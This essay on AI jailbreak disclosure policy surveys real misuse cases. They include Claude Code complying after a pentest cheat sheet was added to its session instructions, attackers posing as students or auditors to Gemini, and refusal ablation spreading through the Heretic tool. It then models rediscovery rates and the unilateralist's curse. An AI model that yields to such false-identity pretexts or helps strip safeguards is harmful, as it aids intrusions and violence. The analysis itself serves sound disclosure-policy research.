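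Within days, researchers at New York University explained that they had built PromptLock as a prototype for an academic paper, *Ransomware 3.0*, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. ESET corrected its account. The prototype worked and caused considerable alarm, but there were no victims and no known attacker.

Mistakes like this can inflate a count of AI misuse long after the correction. The November 2025 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) listed five malicious programs with new AI features that Google had detected that year. One was PromptLock, a university's prototype that the report labeled "experimental", so a reader who counted all five as criminal inventions would have overcounted.

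The same list includes PromptSteal, which collects documents and system information from a victim's computer. It uses an open-weight model, reached through Hugging Face, to write its commands rather than carrying them all with it. Google identified it in June 2025 in attacks on Ukraine by APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. Two months later, ESET announced PromptLock, which also has a language model write its code while it runs. At least one state-backed group was therefore already using the basic idea before the prototype became public. Press coverage of PromptLock may still have brought the idea to criminals who had missed it, but nobody has identified a criminal who learned of it that way.

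Download counts have caused a similar confusion. In September 2025 the AI security company Straiker reported on Villager, an agent released by a Chinese group called Cyberspike for *penetration testing* (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses). People had downloaded it about 10,000 times in two months from the main public repository of Python software. Straiker feared that criminals would adopt Villager as they had adopted Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for security testers that became popular with ransomware gangs.

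The precedent is a good reason to watch Villager, but the download count is weak evidence of attacks. One user may download a package many times, automated systems copy whole repositories, and security companies download suspicious tools to study them. Even if 10,000 separate users downloaded it, they could all be testers. The count gives a rough upper limit on how many people got the tool directly from that source, but it doesn't show how many used it to attack anyone.

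### Commercial agents and false experts

The most serious well-documented intrusions did not require a published agent or, as far as investigators could tell, a published jailbreak. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies and reached tax records, patient files, the civil registry and electoral systems. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), investigators recovered a record of 1,088 prompts from the attacker's servers. Claude Code ran 5,317 commands in response, over 34 sessions.

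Claude had at first refused the requests, correctly recognising them as an attack. The attacker then added a long penetration-testing cheat sheet to the standing instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of every session, and the later sessions complied. This consequential jailbreak used a standard feature of a commercial product and a type of reference document that security workers use all the time. The cheat sheet was presumably written for testers and may well have been public, but Check Point Research did not trace it. If it was public, a publication contributed to this breach, but no disclosure policy for jailbreak research would have covered such an everyday professional document.

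Another operation, Bissa Scanner, compromised more than 900 systems through a publicly known flaw. Its operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent running a Claude model, to read and troubleshoot the scanner's code and to decide which stolen access was most valuable. Check Point Research reported no jailbreak. Requests to fix a bug or sort a list can look harmless even when the program is used for crime, so a model may have no reason to refuse. More advanced attackers exploit this deliberately by splitting a job into small requests that each seem low-risk.

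When attackers do meet refusals, they usually respond by claiming a false identity. Google's November 2025 report describes an attacker with links to China who asked Gemini how to exploit a compromised system. Gemini refused, but gave useful advice once the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition of the kind security students enter. The attacker then used the same story to get help with phishing and other work. An Iranian state-sponsored group posed as students finishing a university project, or as people writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report describes several groups that presented themselves to Gemini as experienced security auditors.

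These stories work because real students, competitors and auditors ask the same questions as attackers. Attackers don't need a paper to think of such stories, since fraudsters have long pretended to be people with a right to ask. Google says it closed the accounts involved and used what it learned to strengthen the model and its filters. Google can only report on attackers it noticed, so its reports may over-represent clumsy ones.

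EvilTokens, a criminal business, sells a phishing service that steals access to victims' email accounts, then uses AI models to find payment details in the emails and draft fraudulent messages in the victim's style. The service jailbreaks the models by telling them that they are working for an authorised security team. Check Point Research points out that the seller writes this jailbreak once and every customer inherits it without needing to know it exists. In the attacker's-choice model of Arora and colleagues, a customer's fixed cost for the exploit falls to the price of a subscription.

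EvilTokens uses open-weight Llama models, run on another company's servers, for its riskiest work. It uses an OpenAI model only for translation, which looks innocent to anyone monitoring it. If the hosting company cut off the service, EvilTokens' operators could move the same Llama models to another host. Meta's released weights are probably the artefact that matters most to this business, because the jailbreak it uses is so simple.

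Google Threat Intelligence Group saw some skilled attackers experimenting with a Claude Code plug-in, available on GitHub, that contains lessons from more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities. Researchers reported these vulnerabilities to the Chinese platform WooYun between 2010 and 2016 and could hardly have foreseen this use. The plug-in gives the model examples to reason from, so that it reads code more like an expert. Google did not connect the plug-in to any victim.

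### Who writes jailbreaks?

The first widely used jailbreaks came from hobbyists. The standard history is *"Do Anything Now"* by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), named after an early family of prompts that told ChatGPT to play a character without rules. The researchers collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and websites and in open datasets. The owners of 28 accounts had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

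In this case, academics mainly collected and tested jailbreaks that other people had already written and published. A criminal who wanted a working jailbreak in 2023 did not need to read a conference paper. But the study covers only public communities in a single year. It cannot show what attackers wrote in private, and it does not trace any of the prompts to a crime. It also does not show where jailbreak methods come from now. Developers have since trained their models against the early prompts, and technical research may be more useful to attackers now that models are harder to jailbreak.

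More recent accounts of criminal forums come mostly from security companies. Check Point Research found forum users debating in spring 2026 whether to use commercial models, pay for a jailbreaking service or run an open-weight model themselves. One user argued that restrictions on commercial models were easy to remove, while another recommended self-hosting to avoid monitoring. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged in February 2026 that criminals seeking money were still experimenting and had made no breakthrough in building their own AI tools, which is why services such as Xanthorox resell commercial models.

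These forum users are choosing between jailbreaks and models that do not need them, much as the attacker in Zhuhai did. The companies do not report how common each preference is, and a screenshot of one user's advice shows only that one person holds that view. A systematic sample of forum posts would be more informative, especially if researchers also recorded whether users cited papers, code repositories or each other. But it would still miss people who don't post, and forum users have reasons to exaggerate their skills.

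### The source of the Boko Haram claim

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite reports that the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram is training its members to jailbreak models so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. Both work in AI safety, and they use the reports to argue that developers urgently need better ways for people to tell them about jailbreaks.

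Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University published a field study on this in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of terrorist factions in north-east Nigeria. Former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, one of them for around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Foreign operatives brought laptops and taught commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, there was also online training. Both main factions then set up units that put fighters' questions to the models and trained other commanders.

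The claim is broadly accurate, although outsiders started the training and only selected people received it. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. The evidence is stronger than a forum boast because Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade, and members of two rival factions, trained through different contacts, gave similar accounts. Still, the accounts are former members' memories, and nobody has published the conversations with the models that would confirm them.

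The harm is harder to measure. One former member said that advice on chemicals had made the group's bombs more powerful. Another said that, because of AI, commanders sent 20 fighters on some missions where they had once sent 200. Juelich did not measure how much the models had improved the group's capabilities, and did not claim that they had enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, similarly said in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that AI was more likely to improve what such groups already do than to produce new types of attack.

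A Google spokesman said in The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle* that the company's experts had reviewed the work and found its model's responses too general to result in misuse. Google has an interest in reaching that conclusion, and its statement covers only its own product, whereas the group switched between models from at least five companies. Meta objected that the research concerned older models. This is a reasonable point about current safeguards, since the methods the interviewees described mostly date from before the end of 2024, but it does not affect whether the misuse happened.

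It is also unclear how much of this help required a jailbreak. The same newspaper reports that fighters asked a chatbot how to jump a defensive trench on motorcycles. They modified the motorcycles and practised, sometimes with fatal results, then used the jumps in a successful attack on a military base. A model would have been unlikely to refuse a question about motorcycle jumps. One former commander recalled simply asking how to build a bomb and getting an answer. Others said the models sometimes refused, and that trained users got round this by rewording the request, consulting their trainers or switching accounts.

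*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) adds that the US Government Accountability Office obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in tests it reported in November 2026. The tests make it more believable that fighters could get such help, but they do not show which methods the fighters used.

Commanders learned to jailbreak from the trainers, but the published accounts do not establish where the trainers learned it. They could have copied prompts from Reddit, read research or experimented until something worked. Many working prompts were public in 2023, so a hobbyist source is quite possible, and nothing in the interviews particularly suggests that the source was a paper.

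### Why a paper would leave little trace

In every case where investigators could identify what an attacker used, it was software, a dataset or a model. No attack was traced to an academic paper, and PromptLock, the only academic prototype among the cases, has no known victims. This is weaker evidence that papers are harmless than it might seem.

Investigators can trace software such as Hexstrike because it leaves its name in logs and its files on disk. An idea from a paper is harder to trace, because an attacker might put it into a prompt in their own words, perhaps in another language, with nothing to show its source. If the idea reached the attacker through a hobbyist's tool, the investigator would name the tool rather than the paper. For example, the jailbreaking skill in Hermes Agent could contain ideas from published research, and Unit 42 would still have had good reason to record it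 only as part of the framework.

Suppose that papers contributed to 20 attacks, and that each attack had a 2% chance of leaving a trace that somebody found and published. The probability that no trace of any of them was published would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so an empty record would be the most likely result. If each attack had a 50% chance of leaving such a trace, the probability of an empty record would be about one in a million. These percentages are only illustrations, but the true chance is surely much closer to 2% for a paper than for a named tool.

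The way cases come to light makes this worse. Check Point Research notes that every operation in its report became known through an attacker's carelessness or an AI provider's monitoring, and none through the victims' own defences. Providers can monitor the models they host, but nobody monitors an open-weight model on an attacker's own computer. Misuse of ablated weights like those in Lermen's experiments would therefore be especially hard to find, so the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that it isn't happening.

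Investigators did recover more than a thousand prompts from the Mexican breach and a detailed log of the agent in Zhuhai, and Google can read what attackers write to Gemini. A sophisticated published method might have been recognisable in these records, but investigators and Google found a cheat sheet, a permissive model and people pretending to be students. This suggests that many attackers have not needed jailbreak research so far. The conclusion applies best to attackers who can get what they want with simple methods, and it could change as developers of hosted models block the easy ones.

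## Would the open-source community have found the method anyway?

Attackers who can use a permissive model or a false identity have little need of published research. A researcher may go further and argue that even the attackers who do need a particular method will soon get it from somebody else. This is the counterfactual argument, and it has three steps:

1. Other people already have the method, or will soon find it without the publication's help.
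2. They will share it in a form that wrongdoers can use.
3. Publishing now therefore adds little to what wrongdoers can do.

Lermen's remark that the open-source community moves fast supports the first step only if the community discovers methods quickly, which would make publishing them matter less. It may instead copy published methods quickly, with somebody getting one working within days of reading about it. Publication then matters more, because a usable version reaches wrongdoers sooner. The two are easy to confuse because both end with strangers uploading modified models. Dates and credits can distinguish them, and the people who spread refusal ablation left good records of both.

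### Ten days from the post to the uploads

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024. Nine days later, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported on LessWrong that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single "direction", a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it reads a request. When they suppressed this pattern, models from several developers stopped refusing most harmful requests. They could also build the change into the weights without further training, and they linked to a notebook with working code.

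Modified versions of Llama 3 soon appeared, and the three described here all used a method that somebody else had published. Featherless, a company that runs open-weight models for its customers, lists two of them. Featherless' *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-ortho-baukit-toxic-n128-v3* (2024) dates an 8-billion-parameter version to 6 May and describes it as an implementation of a research paper on refusal. Featherless' *llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024) dates a 70-billion-parameter version to 7 May and names the paper, Arditi and colleagues' *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. Lermen posted his agent on 11 May and thanked Arditi for helping him get ablation working on Llama 3.

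The best candidate for an independent discoverer is the anonymous user whose modified model Lermen cited. A file listing from January 2025 shows that hjhj3168's upload, *Llama-3-8b-Orthogonalized-exl2*, was nine months old. It must have been uploaded between Llama 3's release and Lermen's post, so it could have come a few days before Arditi and colleagues published. The name makes this unlikely, because Arditi and colleagues had used "orthogonalization" for the step that edits the weights. Lermen also wrote only that the user claimed to have *implemented* the method independently, which could describe someone who wrote their own code for a published idea.

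On 13 June Labonne (2024), in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, gave hobbyists a tutorial and again credited Arditi and colleagues. ("Abliteration" is the hobbyists' name for refusal ablation.)

Copying the method took some effort, and the original researchers made it easier. One reader converted their notebook for use with Llama 3 and posted the result in the comments. The 6 May model's name includes that of the same software library, so its maker may well have used that version. When another reader had trouble reproducing the results on Llama 3, Arditi replied with the settings his team had used. Researchers routinely answer such questions, but when the research is about an attack, their answers are part of what they publish.

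### Had anyone else come close?

These dates show how fast people copied the method, but they can't show how long somebody else would have taken to find it. The work that came before the post is better evidence of that.

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues had already found directions related to harmfulness inside models and used them to strengthen refusals. Their code also included a demonstration that weakened refusals. After Arditi and colleagues posted their method, a researcher on the earlier paper complained in the comments that his team had already shown the same thing. Others disagreed, pointing out that the new method removed refusals much more cleanly, worked on many models and produced permanently altered weights. Arditi and colleagues added a section on related work.

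Nina Rimsky had also published an early way of bypassing refusals from inside a model, but it damaged the model's writing too much to be useful. She later supervised some of the work that led to Arditi and colleagues' post, so her attempt doesn't count as an independent discovery.

The first step of the counterfactual argument is therefore plausible for refusal ablation. At least one other group had most of the ingredients, and somebody would probably have combined them within a year or so. But those ingredients had been public for nearly seven months, and the early uploads and Labonne's tutorial credit the finished method of April 2024. Llama 3 caused part of the rush, since hobbyists wanted to modify the newest model and would have used whatever method was current. Even so, it's hard to conclude from this history that somebody else was two days away from finding the method.

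Arditi and colleagues argued that their method introduced no new risk because cheap alternatives existed. They did not claim that anyone else was close to finding it. Other researchers had removed refusals by training models a little further on harmful examples, and the developers of all the models they tested had released base versions without safety training. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of modified models on Hugging Face, cites one team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 and another that needed 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card.

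This claim about substitutes was correct for a determined wrongdoer, but it doesn't show that publication changed nothing for everybody else. According to research cited in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), ablated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those whose makers removed the safeguards in other ways. People preferred the new method once they had it. Some of them would otherwise have used further training, and others would probably not have bothered, but it's impossible to tell from the counts how many people are in each group.

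### From the method to the tool

People kept copying the method for years after the first uploads, and they did much more than repeat the original work. The open-source index ecosyste.ms dates the repository of a program called Heretic to 21 September 2025, nearly 17 months after the post. Heretic automates refusal ablation, so its users don't need to understand how a model works inside. Its developer wrote his own code but credits Arditi and colleagues, along with later work (Weidmann, 2025, *Heretic*).

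In tests by Heretic's developer, Google's Gemma 3 12B refused 97 of 100 harmful prompts before the tool modified it and 3 afterwards. Two versions that other people had ablated by hand also refused 3, but Heretic's version differed less from the original model on harmless prompts. The developer was testing his own tool on one model, but if the results hold up, hobbyists had improved the published method as well as made it easier to use.

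The number of modified models has grown quickly since then. Weidmann, writing as p-e-w, reported on the GitHub page for his tool, *Heretic*, that other people had made well over 1,000 models with it by March 2026 and well over 3,000 by May. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 ablated models of all kinds in May, according to WXXI News, compared with about 600 in 2024. If most of the Heretic models are among them, a tool less than a year old had produced roughly half.

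*Uncensored AI in the Wild* counted 8,608 repositories in 2025, but the count included models modified by any method, and the search terms included "roleplay", which probably matches many harmless models. None of these figures is a count of people. One user can upload the same model in several sizes, and the 13 million downloads that Weidmann claimed in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) include repeat downloads by the same person.

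In the same article, Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A researcher considering publishing an ablated version of a new open-weight model today can therefore be close to certain of the first two steps of the counterfactual argument, that someone else will make one the same day and upload it. Arditi and colleagues could not have said this in April 2024, when no such tool existed.

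The argument applies similarly well to *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the safety research group FAR.AI, which includes refusal ablation adapted from Arditi and colleagues. The toolkit measures how much dangerous help a model gives once its safeguards are removed. Wrongdoers could already download ablated models when the toolkit came out, so it gave them little new.

Refusal ablation also comes closer than any case in the previous section to linking a research publication with criminals. According to WXXI News, which cites research by the security company Alice, a user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. Nobody has shown that the first user followed the recommendation. The link from the 2024 post to the forum can be traced because Weidmann credited his sources, but a criminal who used Heretic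 would have had no reason to know about the post.

### People who have a method may keep it

The second step, that others will share what they find, gets less attention than the first. Weidmann is clearly willing to share. He told the American broadcaster NPR, in a report that WXXI News republished, that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in their power, and he is working to keep his tool available even if Hugging Face removes ablated models. Sharing takes only a few people like him. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the top 20 providers accounted for nearly 86% of the downloads of modified models, so what "the community" shares depends heavily on the choices of a small group.

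In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. The company published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version for fear of misuse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that other researchers had the technical ability to reproduce its results.

In June of that year Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a model of the same size and would release it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he changed his mind, explaining why in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019). He still didn't regard GPT-2 as especially dangerous, but he now thought that somebody would eventually build a model that was, and that researchers should by then be in the habit of respecting one another's caution. He later found that his code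 didn't reproduce the full performance of OpenAI's model, which shows that people can believe they have a method before they do.

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had publicly released a full-size model. Two days after OpenAI reported this, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, released one with *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too* (2019). One reason they gave was that other people could do the same. OpenAI released its own full model in November.

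This history supports both sides. A replica of the withheld model did come out, as a supporter of the argument would expect, but it took 189 days, and several groups that could have released one earlier had not. All of these groups also worked from OpenAI's published description, so they were replicating GPT-2, not rediscovering it. The episode shows how long withholding a finished model can delay its spread when the method is public, but it gives very little evidence of how soon anyone would have built GPT-2 if OpenAI had never described it.

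Software attackers are even less inclined to share, because an exploit loses value when others learn of it. The attackers in Bilge and Dumitras's study kept their exploits secret for most of a year on average.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers have directly measured how often software flaws are rediscovered. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws that were secret when the exploits' owners acquired them. They checked how many of the flaws other people had since found and made public, and estimated that others would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical collection within a year.

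*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a much higher rate in records of more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android operating system. Between 15% and 20% of the flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the share was 20% within 90 days.

The two studies counted different things. Ablon and Bogart counted only rediscoveries that became public, so they would have missed a flaw that a spy agency also found and kept secret. Their collection also came from professionals, who presumably favoured flaws that others were unlikely to notice. Herr and colleagues counted separate reports of the same flaw to the people who maintained the software, many of whom encouraged such reports. Fixing a flaw also ends the count early, because nobody reports a flaw that no longer exists.

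The lower figure is in one respect more relevant to the counterfactual argument. That argument holds only if somebody else would have found the weakness and made it available, and a private report to the developer does not make it available.

Even by the higher figures, nobody rediscovered most flaws within the year. Those figures come from a time when people did nearly all the searching. WXXI News reports that the most advanced hosted models are getting good at finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, so rediscovery in software is probably faster now. If many people use similar models to examine the same program, they may well find the same flaws at about the same time.

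Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for jailbreaks, and it probably varies widely. Thousands of hobbyists try short prompts on the same few hosted models every day, so two of them could easily find the same trick within a week. A universal jailbreak that takes a team of specialists a month to build is more like an exploit in the RAND collection. Some schemes for rating the severity of jailbreaks already score how easily others could discover them, but they do so by judgement. Developers who pay for reports of jailbreaks could provide measurements by publishing how often two unconnected people report the same one, and how many days apart.

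### How many days does publishing add?

A simple model illustrates how much these rates matter, though it isn't an estimate for any real jailbreak. Suppose a researcher has found a weakness, and the developer will have a complete fix after *T* days whatever the researcher does. Before then, somebody else might find the weakness and publish it. Assume the chance of this is the same every day, at a rate *λ*, so the average wait for the other publication is 1/*λ* days.

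If the researcher publishes now, attackers can use the weakness for all *T* days. If she waits for the fix, they can use it only from the day that somebody else publishes. Publishing now therefore adds a day of exposure for each day before the fix on which nobody else would have published yet. The probability that nobody has done so by day *t* is *e*^(−*λt*). Adding this up from day 0 to day *T* gives the expected number of extra days:

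(1 − *e*^(−*λT*)) / *λ*.

When no fix is possible, as with copies of an open-weight model, *T* is infinite and the expression becomes 1/*λ*. Attackers will then have the method permanently once anyone publishes it, so publishing now only gives it to them sooner.

| How soon somebody else publishes | Fix arrives after | Expected days of exposure added by publishing now |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days on average | 30 days | 12 |
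| 20% chance within 90 days (the Android rate) | 90 days | 81 |
| 5.7% chance within a year (the RAND rate) | 90 days | 89 |
| 14 days on average | never | 14 |
| 5.7% chance within a year (the RAND rate) | never | about 6,200, or 17 years |

At the rediscovery rates measured in software, the argument that someone else would have found the method anyway is very weak against a 90-day embargo, because publishing immediately would add 81 to 89 days of exposure. The argument is stronger if rediscovery takes two weeks on average and a fix takes 30 days, but publishing immediately would still add 12 days. It succeeds only if the average time to rediscovery is much shorter than the time to a fix, and a researcher who relies on it needs some reason to believe this.

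The lack of a fix matters little when rediscovery is fast. If someone else would find the attack in 14 days on average, publishing adds 14 days of exposure for an open-weight model and 12 for a hosted model with a 30-day fix. When rediscovery is slow, it adds 17 years for the open-weight model and 89 days for the hosted one. Publishing therefore does the most harm when the attack is on an open-weight model and hardly anybody else would have found it. An obvious attack on the same model does much less harm, even though nobody can patch the downloaded copies.

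The 17-year figure assumes that the first year's rate continues indefinitely, which it probably doesn't. Ablon and Bogart themselves put the average life of an exploit and its underlying flaw at 6.9 years. Several other assumptions are also questionable:

- **Every rediscoverer publishes.** If only one in five does, an average rediscovery time of 14 days becomes an average wait of 70 days for the next publication. With a 30-day fix, publishing now then adds about 24 days, twice as many as before.
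- **The other publication is just as usable.** Somebody else might publish a vague description where the researcher would have released working code. The rate *λ* has to be the rate for something equally useful to an attacker.
- **Publication doesn't change the date of the fix.** Vendors tend to patch sooner when a flaw becomes public early, as the earlier work by Arora and colleagues suggests. Publishing would then shorten *T*, and the formula would overstate the added exposure.
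- **Every day of exposure does the same harm.** Attackers may need time to adopt a method, in which case the first days matter least, or they may rush to use it before the fix.

The model also leaves out what defenders gain from publication, so even a large number of added days does not by itself show that a researcher should wait.

### The "day or two" objection

Lermen's critic suggested waiting a day or two, on the assumption that somebody else was about to build the same agent. But with the model's constant rate, the expected remaining wait doesn't get shorter as time passes. If the average wait is two days and nobody has published after two days, the average remaining wait is still two days. The critic could then give the same advice again, and a researcher who kept following it would stay silent until somebody else published, however long that took.

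In practice the researcher doesn't know the rate, but she could learn about it by waiting. If rediscovery took two days on average, the chance of nobody publishing for two weeks would be *e*^(−7), or about 0.1%. Two weeks of silence would therefore be strong evidence that the community was slower than she had thought, and that publishing would add more than two days. Unlike most predictions about misuse, the claim that somebody else is about to publish is easy to test, because the researcher only has to wait.

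For a hosted model, the delay also ends when the developer fixes the weakness. Llama 3's weights were public, so a fix could not reach copies that people had already downloaded. Lermen could have waited two days to see whether another agent appeared. If none did, he would have had to decide whether the warning alone justified publishing.

### The unilateralist's curse

Other researchers who have found the method may be asking themselves the same question, and some may already have decided to stay silent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. Each member estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and the estimates contain errors. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the whole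 group. The larger the group, the more likely it is that at least one member is far too optimistic.

Suppose five teams have independently found the same attack, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each team has a 20% chance of misjudging this and publishing, the probability that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The attack therefore has about a 67% chance of becoming public, even though each team is likely to judge correctly.

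The team that publishes first can try to excuse itself with the counterfactual argument that the attack would probably have come out anyway. This is correct as a prediction, because the probability that at least one of the other four teams would have published is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

Predicting that someone else will publish is a poor excuse for publishing, though. The other four teams can make the same argument, and if all five act on it, the chance of publication rises from 67% to 100%. Even if the prediction is right, the first team is still responsible for 41% of the harm, which is a lot if the attack is dangerous. Leahy reasoned in roughly this way about GPT-2. He couldn't stop other people from releasing a replica, but he could avoid making their caution pointless.

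The other teams' restraint is also evidence that publishing would be harmful. Suppose publishing is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and a team has an 80% chance of favouring it if it would be beneficial and a 20% chance if it would be harmful. A team that favours publishing, and knows nothing about the others' views, should be 80% confident that it is right. If it then learns that four equally well-informed teams have independently studied the same attack and decided against publishing, its confidence should fall to about 1.5%. Real teams read the same papers and share the same prejudices, so their judgements are less independent and the drop should be smaller, but a team that is alone in wanting to publish still has good reason to reconsider.

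A team that finds an attack rarely knows whether it is the only one. Other teams may be silent because they decided against publishing, because they are still finishing their own paper, or because they have not found the attack. Only a decision against publishing is evidence that publishing would be harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that members of a group talk to one another where they can, and otherwise give weight to what the group would decide together. Researchers who find an attack can often ask colleagues who have worked on similar weaknesses, or ask the developer whether anybody else has reported it. They could then learn about both the rate of rediscovery and whether other discoverers thought the attack should be published.

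The curse also assumes that publication is harmful. If it is beneficial, having more independent teams helps, because one of them will probably publish even if the others are too timid. Publishing first is therefore not wrong in itself, but it is hard to justify if the benefits were doubtful and the author relied on the assumption that somebody else would have published anyway.

A long series of publications can have a similar effect without any two teams finding the same thing. Arditi and colleagues were largely right, as was Lermen, that their work added little to what was already available. But if ten publications in a row each made an attack 20% cheaper, it would end up costing about a tenth of what it did at the start, even though each researcher could truthfully have said that the attack was already possible.

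## Do defenders gain more from publication than attackers?

A series of small publications can make an attack much easier to carry out, but developers read the same papers and may learn from them how to stop it. How much this helps depends mostly on what a developer can do after reading about an attack, which differs sharply between hosted and open-weight models.

### The offence-defence balance of knowledge

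Scholars of international relations use the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied the idea to research by asking whether publishing a finding increases or decreases deliberate misuse. They set aside accidents and the general benefits of open science, so an unfavourable balance would not by itself mean that a researcher should withhold the finding.

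An attacker gains nothing from a paper if he would have discovered the knowledge himself, got it from other attackers or read it in somebody else's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the last possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Under that rule, an author can't use the usual argument that another researcher would publish the method anyway, but can still point out that criminals already have it.

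Attackers also have to find the research and understand it before they can use it, and they may need money, equipment or skills that the paper does not supply. They can sometimes use defensive research too, for example by studying a detector's design to learn how to evade it.

Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. As in Ovadya and Whittlestone's scheme, different kinds of release help different people. Code matters more to less skilled people, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper. A scientific insight helps skilled people who had nearly reached it themselves, and trained weights help people who cannot afford the training.

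For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe again ask who would have had the knowledge anyway and who can apply it. A warning is redundant if the defenders already know about the danger. They then add three factors:

- how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication
- whether an effective solution exists, which is less likely when the weakness is part of how the system works
- how difficult and expensive it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it

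Software flaws do well on the last two. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. He acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Blaze came from computer security, where people expect disclosure, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

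Shevlane and Dafoe considered much AI research closer to research on locks than to research on software, because the weaknesses it exposes are harder to fix. In 2019, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which no patch can fix. Software might detect the fake, but somebody would have to run it on private calls and deal with the false alarms. Attackers can also learn to avoid detectors. Grover's developers, who built a model that generates fake news articles, found that the articles its detector missed were harder to detect afterwards, unless they trained the detector on many of them.

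Defenders are also often large technology companies whose own AI researchers are more likely than anyone to discover a paper's insight themselves, so publication adds less to what they know. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

They were writing a year after GPT-2, about AI being used to exploit weaknesses in society. A jailbreak paper describes a weakness in the AI system itself, and the developer of a hosted model can change that system for every user at once. Their strongest reason for pessimism therefore applies less directly to jailbreaks of hosted models, if an effective fix exists. Without one, defence is again left to the fraud victims and public authorities they were worried about.

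### Old techniques against new models

In July 2026 FAR.AI tested whether developers had found effective fixes for published techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) covers 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities, with a few of the researchers' own. The researchers usually built a new version of a technique's underlying mechanism instead of copying the exact prompt, because they expected developers to have blocked widely circulated prompts.

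The techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tested all 1,500 against four hosted models, using requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain to save money, then retested the promising ones on larger sets. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain.

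| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

About one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak for Grok, as were more than three-quarters of the expert's attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, estimates the cost on Grok at only $24 for cyberattacks alone. It also notes that a person could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine.

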